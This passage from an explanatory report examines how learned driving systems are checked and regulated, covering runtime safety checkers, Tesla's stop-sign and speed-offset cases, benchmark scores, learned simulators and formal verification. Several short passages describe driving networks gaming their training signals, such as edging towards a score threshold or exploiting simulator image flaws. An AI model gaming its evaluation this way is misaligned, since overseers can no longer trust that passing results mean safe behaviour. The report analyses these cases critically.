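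Their longer report splits this model into two parts. The "local model" contains the current road layout and other road users' positions, so it corresponds roughly to the scene representation. The "domain model" describes how things move and interact, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and use it in verified code. To check the local model the same way, they would need an independent source of truth about what is on the road.

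In the braking example, suppose the perception system estimates that the car in front is 50 metres away when it is 30 metres away. The checker compares 50 metres with the required 35 and lets the network hold its speed. The formula and the code are both correct, but the actual gap is 5 metres too short.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite RSS as a safety function that can repeat the driving software's perception errors when both use the same local model. If perception misses a pedestrian, both the driving software and the checker will ignore that person. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues accept that their guard's corrections, too, are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

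In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other". Because of these changes, it never established which way she was moving. Even though the car had detected her, a safety rule that relied on her predicted path would have had no reliable prediction to check.

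A simpler sensing system can reduce this dependence. Automatic emergency braking can use radar and a basic model of the car's motion. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can provide strong assurance for such a system under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current systems helped somewhat against rear-end crashes but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

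The guard for TransFuser v6 includes a similar radar check. It brakes for any solid object on the planned path, even one the network does not recognise. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, but the radar check detected the wall.

The checker could also have its own perception system, which could detect objects without identifying them and put a generous safety margin around each one. The benefit depends on how rarely the systems fail together, as with the three voting subsystems in the 2017 RSS paper. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate full independence, because some scenes are hard for every system. NVIDIA lists perception among the functions in its rule-based safety layer, so the layer's checks may not depend entirely on the end-to-end model's perception.

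Software can compare the manoeuvre stated in a vision-language-action model's written reasoning with the planned path, but such a check would repeat the model's perception errors. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and judged a third of them unreliable. Of those 50, 43 relied on claims about the scene that the images did not adequately support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane.

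Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Mismatches are a useful warning sign, so Yu and colleagues built monitors that use other AI models to find them. Giving the monitors lane information helped, because without it a path around a bend can look like a lane change. False alarms were still common, and they concluded that checking for mismatches was not enough to monitor safety.

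Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station. The normal control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a highly reliable shutdown system takes over if both fail. In a car, a separate AI safety system would sit between the main driving system and a conventional emergency backup.

Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect an unknown obstruction at close range and brake hard. The safety system between them could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes. This middle system would not need to be nearly perfect, because it would only have to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

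The final guarantee would still depend on the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several specialised backups, each for a narrow set of conditions such as city traffic or motorways, and another component to choose between them. Like Koopman and colleagues' small operating regions, this approach requires the system to recognise the current conditions correctly. Engineers would also have to show that the backups cover the important hazards, even though software without machine learning can build only a crude picture of the road.

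## Driving rules as training targets, data filters and legal standards

Developers can apply a driving rule during training, by choosing which recordings a network learns from or by scoring the paths it practises. A developer who removes a rule from the onboard software may still be enforcing it this way, although it can be harder to tell whether the car obeys. Regulators can also hold the finished car to the same rule.

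### The stop sign

In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions under which a car could pass through an all-way stop without stopping. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

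Engineers had deliberately written an exception to the law. Tesla discussed it twice in January 2022 with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the function. Because the exception was explicit, Tesla could describe exactly when a car would roll through a junction and switch that behaviour off. Problems at junctions continued after the update. When Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023, failure to stop completely was again cited as an example of unsafe behaviour (Fortune, 2023).

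Tesla's Version 12 replaced the code for stop signs with learning from human drivers. By Tesla's count, only 0.5% of drivers stop completely. During Musk's test drive in August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign and drove over the painted marker without stopping, according to InsideEVs.

Imitation fails here. Suppose, for example, that 995 of 1,000 recorded drivers cross the stop line at 2 metres per second and five stop. A network that minimises the squared difference from the human speed will learn the average, 1.99 metres per second. A planner that samples from a range of human-like paths would do slightly better, stopping about once in 200 attempts.

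To teach the car to stop, developers have to change what it learns from. They could keep only the recordings in which the car's speed reaches zero before the line, which would leave 5,000 clips out of a million. This filter applies the old rule to recordings instead of to the car's plan. Musk said only that Tesla had "artificially trained" the car to obey the sign, so Tesla may have used a different method, such as giving full stops more weight or penalising rolling ones. All of these methods require someone to define a full stop.

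The rule therefore remained after the code was removed, but compliance became harder to check. With the 2020 software, an engineer could read the conditions in the code and know what the car would do once it had detected the sign. With a learned planner, engineers have to rely on tests. A car must pass about 3,000 stop signs without a failure before testers can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than one in a thousand. The result applies only to the version of the network they tested, and only to signs and traffic like those in the test.

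### What the PDM score measures

Researchers often write their rules into a scoring formula. The most widely used one in recent work is the PDM score of the NAVSIM benchmark, named after the Predictive Driver Model behind the hand-written planner PDM-Closed. NAVSIM takes a planner's path for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it through recorded traffic and calculates

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

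- NC, for no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. A collision does not count if another vehicle hits the car while it is standing still.
- DAC, for drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the permitted road surface and 1 otherwise.
- EP, for ego progress, compares the distance the car covers along its route with the distance PDM-Closed could safely cover. It runs from 0 to 1.
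- TTC, for time to collision, is 0 if the car ever comes within about a second of a crash, assuming that it holds its speed and direction. Otherwise it is 1.
- C, for comfort, is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the car in front brakes and the planner proposes to brake hard. The car stays on the road, hits nothing and covers 80% of the reference distance, but exceeds the comfort limit. The path scores 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.75. If the car also put a wheel off the road, the score would be zero.

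The formula closely resembles the one that Mosaic uses to choose paths, and it relies on a hand-written planner to decide how much progress is reasonable. But it contains very little of the traffic code. It has no term for stop signs or traffic lights, so a path that runs a red light through an empty junction incurs no penalty. NAVSIM's second version adds traffic-light compliance, lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026, *DriveSafer*).

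### Training planners on the score

A score like this can also serve as a training target. Hydra-MDP, a research planner, learns to predict, from sensor data alone, the scores that hand-written rules would give to a large fixed set of paths. The rules need exact positions and a map, so the training scores are computed from recorded drives, where both are available.

DriveSafer turns some of the rules into penalties. Sural and Rajkumar started with DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar and averages 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM. Despite that average, its path scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes. They call these catastrophic failures and say that simple rule-based planners could easily avoid such mistakes.

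They added three penalties to the training. One is the share of planned waypoints that fall outside the drivable area. Another applies to each waypoint and each nearby road user:

penalty = max(0, d_col − d)

Here d is the distance between them, and the penalty applies only when d is less than d_col. If d_col is 3 metres, a waypoint 2 metres from a pedestrian adds a penalty of 1, and a waypoint 4 metres away adds nothing. The third penalises jerk above a set threshold.

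DriveSafer also applies rules during the drive. It varies the network's preferred path by altering heading and speed by 5% and shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the network's second and third choices, scores all the candidates using a map and its own forecasts of other road users, and picks the safest. This requires the car to know its position to within a lane.

The average score rose to 90.3, and catastrophic failures fell by 48%:

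| Scenes with a score of zero | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 653 | 340 |
| Car left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Other failures | 205 | 186 |

Almost all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Other failures, including collisions, fell by only 9%, probably because a map shows exactly where the road ends, while avoiding a collision requires predicting what others will do. Sural and Rajkumar did not report separate results for the training penalties and the onboard selection, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the rule the network learned and how much the car still needed to apply while driving. Even with both, about one scene in 36 scored zero.

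### Loopholes and Waymo's Critic

A network trained on a hand-written score learns whatever raises the score, including behaviour the score's designers did not want. The time-to-collision term in the PDM score is all or nothing. A path that stays just outside the one-second limit earns as many points on this term as one that leaves five seconds, and it often earns more for progress. Training on the score therefore pushes the planner towards the limit. Engineers can prevent this with a graded penalty for getting close, but if they set it too high, the car may fail to pass parked vehicles. NVIDIA encountered a similar problem when it rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for its written reasoning.

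Waymo evaluates its driving system with another AI system, the Waymo Critic. Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the driving system risks evaluating its own work. The Critic searches the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week, and tens of billions of simulated miles, for undesirable behaviour, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo says it assesses safety, compliance with traffic law, braking comfort and how smoothly the car turns.

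A learned grader can penalise awkward driving that nobody has managed to write as a formula, but it also makes the specification harder to read. Anyone can see from the PDM score's formula that it lacks a traffic-light term, while a gap in what the Critic has learned would show up only when it passed bad driving. If the Critic and the driving system learned from similar data, they might also fail in the same situations. Waymo does not give the Critic's error rate or say which of its standards people wrote and which it learned.

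People can also supply the grades. Guan and colleagues describe a move towards benchmarks that account for human preferences, and list human ratings among the signals developers use to train planners. The specification then consists of many individual judgments, and nobody has to write down the principle behind them.

### Elluswamy's case for learning values

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argued in 2025 that learning should replace much of the specification as well as the planner. In a post that qwagrox reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he listed as his first reason for end-to-end driving that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and learning them from data is easier. He also wrote that this approach puts Tesla on the right side of the bitter lesson.

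Elluswamy's main example is a large puddle that the car can either drive through or avoid by entering the oncoming lane. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the view ahead is long enough to show that nothing is coming. He says a person can weigh this trade-off at a glance, while programmers would struggle to write it down. Another example, reported by Teslarati, is judging whether animals on the road intend to cross. He calls such decisions "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzles about choosing between harms, and argues that training on human driving gives the car values that match people's.

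This is a good argument about preferences. No law defines how large a puddle must be to justify a detour, and the weights in a hand-written cost function were only an engineer's estimate of what passengers and other drivers would want. A network trained on how thousands of drivers deal with puddles may well estimate those preferences better. For decisions like this, learning did replace part of the specification.

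But one safety condition in the puddle example is easy to write down. Suppose the detour takes four seconds at 10 metres per second, and oncoming cars may travel at 20. The two cars would together cover 120 metres in that time, so the driver needs a clear view of at least 120 metres. A developer could enforce that minimum and let the network decide whether to avoid the puddle.

Stop signs are a harder case for Elluswamy. When 99.5% of recorded drivers roll through them, a network that learns its values from the recordings will do the same. Tesla had to override the human data because regulators applied a different standard. Human behaviour and the law also differ on speeding, and Tesla's disagreement with regulators over that lasted longer.

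qwagrox, a blogger, replies that end-to-end driving trades verifiability for scale, because engineers struggle to explain why a single network acted as it did. The network might have learned to steer around any dark, reflective patch, and would then swerve for a black plastic sheet. That example is hypothetical, but Tesla acknowledges the underlying problem. Elluswamy told a conference that Tesla had used an explicit, modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", as Understanding AI reports. Notes on his slides by captaincaptain, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges of going from pixels to control. The network has to find the right causal link between about two billion input tokens and two outputs, steering and acceleration.

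Testers can partly audit a car's learned values by showing it a thousand puddles and recording what it does. But they can't directly see how it weighs a wet road against an empty oncoming lane, or know that the weighting will hold in the next scene. Engineers could at least read hand-written weights, even if it was hard to predict how they would interact.

### Rules that apply from outside

Legal standards for automated driving differ widely in precision. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a formula for vehicles that cut in. The automated car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle entering its lane if, among other conditions, the time to collision at that moment is longer than

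v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is the speed difference in metres per second. This is the time to collision that a car needs if it takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the speeds differ by 12 metres per second, the threshold is 1.35 seconds. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the assumptions in IEEE 2846, the formula depends on how vehicles move, so it applies equally to learned and hand-written planners. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a much less exact standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

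Tesla's system in Europe is driver assistance, which falls under UN Regulation 171. Tesla filed *Article 39* under the EU procedure for technology that existing rules do not accommodate. The company argues that its neural network is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for five exemptions. One would let the car initiate manoeuvres on highways without requiring the driver's hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver. Another would let it exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

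Tesla supports the speed request with 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the system was speeding. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Tesla is comparing the car with other drivers instead of the legal standard, so a car that speeds along with everyone else passes.

The incompatibility is also narrower than Tesla suggests. A speed limit applies to how fast the car travels, whatever computation produced the speed. Some other requirements, such as asking the driver to put their hands on the wheel, constrain what the network can do, but a regulator can check those from outside the network too.

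Tesla's broader case relies on crash statistics. In North America in 2025, cars using Full Self-Driving had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, so drivers may have used the system mostly where driving was easier. A person was also supervising, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. On highways, cars using the system in North America had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, almost the same as the 0.117 for manually driven Teslas in Europe with the same safety features.

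The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 after more than a year and a half of tests on its track and on public roads. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

Several countries objected to the speed offset, a setting that let drivers allow the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla disabled the function, according to trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was illegal. Germany's transport ministry agreed to a 10% offset and required a new name for the system, according to Herger's *Germany Reaches an Agreement with Tesla and Plans to Approve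 FSD Soon* (2026).

In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum offset to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, this lowered the highest setting from 150 km/h to 110. The offset also returns to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Ten EU countries had approved the system by then. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries representing a large enough share of the population, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

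Tesla's learned driver still has an explicit speed setting, which regulators could specifically object to and Tesla could change with a software update. The cap does not prevent all speeding. For example, if the network misreads a sign, the car can stay within 10% of the wrong limit.

### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates problems after the cars are on the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with Full Self-Driving engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

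Many of the reports concern red lights. NHTSA identified 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stop or stay stopped, or that displayed the wrong signal. In six further cases, a car entered a junction on red and crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop, so the network did not always miss the light entirely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault.

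A second group of reports describes cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way down a road. One of these manoeuvres is the one Elluswamy used to illustrate good judgment. The complaints do not show whether the cause was an error in perceiving the road or in weighing the risks, and the two are hard to distinguish inside a single network.

These numbers cannot give a failure rate, because owners do not report every violation and some complaints may be mistaken, but they show that a regulator can identify a breach without seeing any code. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, since Tesla's safety case depends on their supervision. The investigation continued into 2026, and NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to answer some of its questions.

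A repair for this fault is harder to verify than the one for the rolling stop. In 2022, Tesla could identify the function that broke the rule and disable it everywhere. NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at the Joppa junction, but if Tesla did so by retraining, only further driving can show whether the car now behaves correctly at other junctions.

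## Learned simulators and formal models of traffic

After retraining a network, a developer needs to know what the car will do at junctions it has not yet driven through, and how other drivers will react. Driving through every junction takes too long, so developers use learned simulators to sample possible futures and formal models to set bounds on them.

Consider a car waiting to cross a junction while another approaches from the side. A learned simulator might generate a thousand runs in which the other driver keeps a steady speed, slows down or turns off. If the driver accelerates hard in only one run in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the thousand will include it. A formal model covers that case if its acceleration limit is high enough, but it doesn't estimate how likely the case is or produce images for a camera-based network to react to.

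### How a learned simulator works

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system that generates camera video for testing driving networks. The system starts from a real camera image and a text description of the weather and light. It also receives a simple drawing of the scene from the camera's viewpoint, with lane lines, signs and a box for each road user. A memory of earlier frames helps keep the video consistent.

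In each cycle of the test, the driving network plans a path from the latest images. A separate program, AlpaSim, moves the car along that path, updates the other road users' positions and draws the new lanes and boxes. OmniDreams turns the drawing into realistic frames, starting from random noise much as Alpamayo-R1's action decoder does. The network then plans again from the new frames.

If the car in front brakes, AlpaSim moves that car's box closer and OmniDreams generates what the camera would see. The learned part therefore mainly determines how the scene looks, while a recording or a separate traffic model usually determines what other drivers do.

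NVIDIA built OmniDreams by further training Cosmos, a general video model, on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. In the closed-loop tests, OmniDreams generated video in chunks of 533 milliseconds, and every vehicle's movements were fixed in advance for the whole chunk. The tests therefore cannot show how a network would respond to something that changes within a chunk, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers almost 11 metres.

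The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very wide range of videos, which lets Waymo simulate events its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's actions, the scene layout or a text description. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and test whether it could safely have gone first. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

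In earlier simulation work, Waymo generated synthetic sensor data from a "compact structured world representation". Like OmniDreams, that system used an explicit description of the scene. A developer who removes the object list from the driving network may therefore still need one to run the simulator.

### How realistic the simulations are

NVIDIA measured realism with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of generated and real video. Lower scores are better. The scores below are for 20-second simulations by two versions of OmniDreams. Each version learned from a larger "teacher" model, and the second version's teacher could take longer stretches of video into account.

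| Teacher | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Long context | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

Each new frame builds on generated frames, so small errors accumulate and the video becomes less realistic. Training with a longer context slows this drift, but the final five seconds still score almost three times as badly as the first five. NVIDIA says the quality stays decent even after minutes of simulation.

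Realistic textures do not guarantee that objects are in the right places, so NVIDIA also ran standard detection software on the generated video. The vehicle detector scored 0.40 out of 1, and the lane detector scored 0.83. The comparison does not include the same detectors' scores on real footage, so it does not show how many of the errors come from OmniDreams rather than from the detectors.

For a developer, the most useful test of a simulator is whether it ranks driving networks correctly. NVIDIA ran four networks through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D. Both simulators produced the same ranking for collisions and road departures combined. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Three of the four were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The test also compared OmniDreams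 with another simulator rather than with real driving, although NuRec should be accurate near the recorded path and the test counted only incidents within four metres of it.

OmniDreams has a clearer advantage when the car leaves the recorded path. NuRec then has to show views that no camera recorded, and its realism falls rapidly. OmniDreams can fill in the missing views and remains much more stable, but a plausible view may still be wrong. OmniDreams also needs far more computing power than NuRec.

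If an engineer adds an unusual object, such as an animal, to the first image but not to the drawing of boxes, the inputs conflict and the object may move strangely or look distorted. NVIDIA reduced this problem by randomly removing boxes during training, so the model learned to infer from the images how objects move.

Other developers have published less evidence. Waymo announced its model with demonstrations but no realism figures. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving, says that tests in its GAIA-3 simulator closely match real-world results and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Neither claim includes an error rate for crashes.

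In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging these models in safety-critical uses. They warn that a simulation can look flawless and still be physically wrong, and that any system trained in it learns the error. For instance, if simulated cars stop too quickly on wet roads, a driving network could learn to follow too closely and still pass every test in the same simulator.

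### What learned simulators replaced

The clearest case of a learned simulator replacing a hand-built one is at comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that runs its openpilot software. Its older simulator used hand-coded 3D geometry to shift recorded video and show the road from a slightly different position. This worked for small sideways movements, but it could reproduce only small changes in speed. As comma.ai explains in *openpilot 0.11*, its driving networks therefore had few training examples of speeding up or slowing down to a sensible speed, and they did not reliably set one on motorways.

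The networks also learned to exploit flaws in the simulated images. If shifted frames always had a blurred edge on one side, for instance, a network could use the blur to determine which way to steer. Engineers could write more simulator rules or restrict what the network could learn, but both slowed progress.

comma.ai replaced its hand-built training tools in two steps. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* removed a hand-tuned optimiser that calculated the correct steering and speed for the network to copy. A learned model took over this job. In training, it could see where the human driver ended up, so it could show the network how to get there from a simulated mistake. In early 2026, version 0.11 replaced the geometric video simulator as well. The new one is a network with 2 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. comma.ai describes the result as the first robotics system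 shipped to real users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

According to comma.ai, the new driving network chooses motorway speeds more confidently, and the simulated images improve with more data and a larger model. Both findings fit Sutton's argument. comma.ai also hypothesizes that a driving network will not cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. However, learned simulators have their own flaws.

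Hand-built simulators remain in use for other work. For version 0.10, comma.ai used 25 scenarios in CARLA, which has hand-built scenery, to test how well its network detected a stopped car. Simulators with very simple graphics suit reinforcement learning because they can run huge numbers of simulations at once. Even OmniDreams relies on AlpaSim for vehicle physics and control.

End-to-end driving increased the need for learned simulators. A modular planner can run in simulation on a list of objects, as in nuPlan, but a network that drives from camera input needs images that change with its actions. Replaying a recording does not provide those images, and Waymo says replay alone is not enough.

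The same models can also be trained to drive. NVIDIA retrained OmniDreams to output a path and compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, which has about five times as many parameters. In 574 simulated scenes, the share with a collision was 4.2% for OmniDreams and 6.9% for Alpamayo. This suggests that learning to predict video helps a network learn to drive, though *World Models* lists the value of photorealistic generation for planning as an open question.

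### Scenarios written as programs

Formal models of traffic start from explicit descriptions. Scenic, a programming language for writing them, lets an engineer define a family of scenes in a short program. A program could place the braking car 20 to 50 metres ahead, let it start braking at any moment in the next five seconds and set its braking rate between 2 and 8 metres per second squared. Each run picks one value from each range and passes the resulting scene to a simulator.

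Scenic programs can describe which values are possible and how likely each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of language for modelling traffic and report some success in practice. Running a Scenic program is still only testing, but its ranges are explicit, so an engineer can see what it leaves out, and a verifier could try to cover every value. Developers use Scenic before a car drives, and it is not part of the car's software.

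### Everywhere another car could be

Reachability analysis calculates every position another vehicle could occupy. The method starts with the vehicle's measured position and speed, then applies every acceleration that the model allows:

Rₖ₊₁ = A·Rₖ ⊕ B·U

Rₖ is the set of positions and speeds the vehicle could have after k time steps, and U is the set of accelerations it could choose. A and B come from the equations of motion, and ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) then takes the positions from Rₖ and adds the vehicle's shape to get all the space the vehicle could occupy.

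In the junction example, suppose the approaching car is 5 metres long, its front bumper is 40 metres from the crossing point, and it is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3, and the speed limit is 14 metres per second (50 km/h). The car would travel the shortest distance by braking as hard as possible and the longest by accelerating to the speed limit.

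| Time | Shortest distance travelled | Longest distance travelled | Road it could occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 m | 11.5 m | 1.0 to 11.5 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 m | 25.3 m | 1.3 to 25.3 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 m | 39.3 m | 1.3 to 39.3 m |
| 4 s | 6.3 m | 53.3 m | 1.3 to 53.3 m |

The last column measures from where the front bumper started, and its lower figure allows for the length of the car. The approaching car needs at least 3.05 seconds to reach the crossing point. If the waiting car can clear the junction in 3 seconds, the two cannot collide there as long as the other driver stays within the limits. A planner that assumed constant speed would predict that the approaching car arrives after 4 seconds, and might approve a crossing that takes 3.5 seconds.

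Checking only at whole seconds would also approve the 3.5-second crossing, because the approaching car has not reached the junction at 3 seconds and the waiting car has left it by 4 seconds. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) calculates its sets at discrete time steps, so engineers using this approach need short steps or an extra margin.

The 3.05 seconds also depends on the assumptions. If the other driver may break the speed limit, the time falls to 2.81 seconds. If the limit holds but the measurements could be wrong by 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second, it falls to 2.93 seconds. Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with its braking assumptions, the guarantee states these conditions explicitly and fails if one of them is false.

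### Avoiding too much caution

After 4 seconds, the approaching car could be anywhere on a 52-metre stretch of road, and the area it could occupy grows even faster if the car can change lanes. A planner that avoids every possible position may find no way through busy traffic.

Traffic rules can shrink the area a car can reach. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives an example with a no-passing sign. Simply removing the forbidden part of the road leaves positions that a car could reach only by driving through that part. The paper's method accounts for the car's motion and leaves a smaller area that still contains every legal manoeuvre.

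The reachable area can also be based on how the other driver has behaved so far. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) calculates it from the control actions that a vehicle's observed motion suggests are likely. In the junction example, if the approaching driver seems unlikely to accelerate at more than 1 metre per second squared, the earliest arrival moves from 3.05 to 3.42 seconds. This gives the waiting car more time, but the result no longer covers a driver who suddenly accelerates harder.

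Reachable sets can also cover road users that the car cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that hidden areas might contain a vehicle, at a range of possible positions and speeds. In simulations of three junctions with blocked views, its planner avoided every collision and kept a reasonable speed, but three junctions are too few to show how it would perform across a whole city.

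### Reachable sets in real cars

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) checked whether the space the automated car could occupy ever overlapped with the space other road users could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances to the car's motion. They demonstrated the method in early test drives with a research car at Carnegie Mellon University. Matthias Althoff later led much of this research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM).

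Later work turned the method into a safety layer. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that engineers cannot verify every traffic situation in advance, so the car should verify each planned path as it drives. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define the goal as "legal safety", which means that the car must never cause an accident, whatever other road users do within traffic rules. The layer checks a planner's intended path and provides a fallback for critical situations.

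Like a runtime checker based on RSS, this layer works with any planner that outputs a path. TUM (2020) reported that in simulations of everyday traffic, the layer prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make the car drive worse. However, legal safety does not cover a driver who runs a red light, the situation in which Janssen and colleagues tested their fallback planner.

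*SanDRA* (2025) combines reachable sets with a language model that helps decide what the car should do, such as following the vehicle ahead. The system uses other drivers' most likely paths to rule out options that would break traffic rules, and reachable sets to rule out options that could cause a collision. It can therefore use forecasts for ordinary interaction without relying on them for safety. As with the earlier methods, the guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and motion models.

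The road evidence for these methods comes from research vehicles, not production cars. These demonstrations show that a computer can do the calculations while the car is driving, but not how often real traffic violates the methods' assumptions over millions of miles.

### Proving how a steering network responds

A safety layer treats the driving network as a black box. Proving properties of the network itself is harder. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (September 2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher attempted this for networks that steer directly from camera images. They wanted to establish whether fog, darkness or low sun could alter the steering enough to take the car out of its lane.

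The researchers worked entirely in the CARLA simulator, with a Tesla Model 3 driving at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h). The networks controlled only the steering. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, the researchers trained one network in clear conditions and another in all four conditions. The networks had between about 5,000 and 102,000 neurons. Larger networks take longer to verify, so they trained these small networks to imitate larger ones.

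The proof needs a mathematical description of the images the camera might produce. Verifiers often let each pixel change independently by a small amount, but a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues instead captured a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_disturbed − x_clear)

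At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the disturbance is at full strength. This reduces thousands of changing pixels to one unknown number between 0 and 1.

A small example shows why testing only the two ends is not enough. Suppose the steering error is

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 0.5)

The error is zero at s = 0 and s = 1 but reaches 0.5 halfway between them. A verifier calculates a range that contains the error for every value of s. The simplest version calculates the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so their sum must lie between −1 and 1, which is correct but too wide. Splitting the range of s into quarters narrows the result to between −0.25 and 0.75.

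Ghalan and colleagues used a more precise method called CROWN, which tracks straight-line upper and lower limits through every layer of the network. They split each range of s into 16 parts.

They then calculated how much steering error the car could tolerate. The lane was 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which left 0.67 metres on each side. For a small steering error Δδ that lasts for time T, the sideways drift is

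y = v²·T²·Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the car's speed and L is the distance between its front and rear axles. With T at 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole margin. The verifier certified a network if its steering error, averaged over positions along the road, could never exceed this limit. The strength of the disturbance could vary from position to position.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
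|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Certified; stayed in lane | Refused; left lane | Refused; left lane |
| Highway, all conditions | Certified; stayed in lane | Certified; stayed in lane | Certified; stayed in lane |
| Arterial, clear only | Refused; left lane | Refused; left lane | Refused; left lane |
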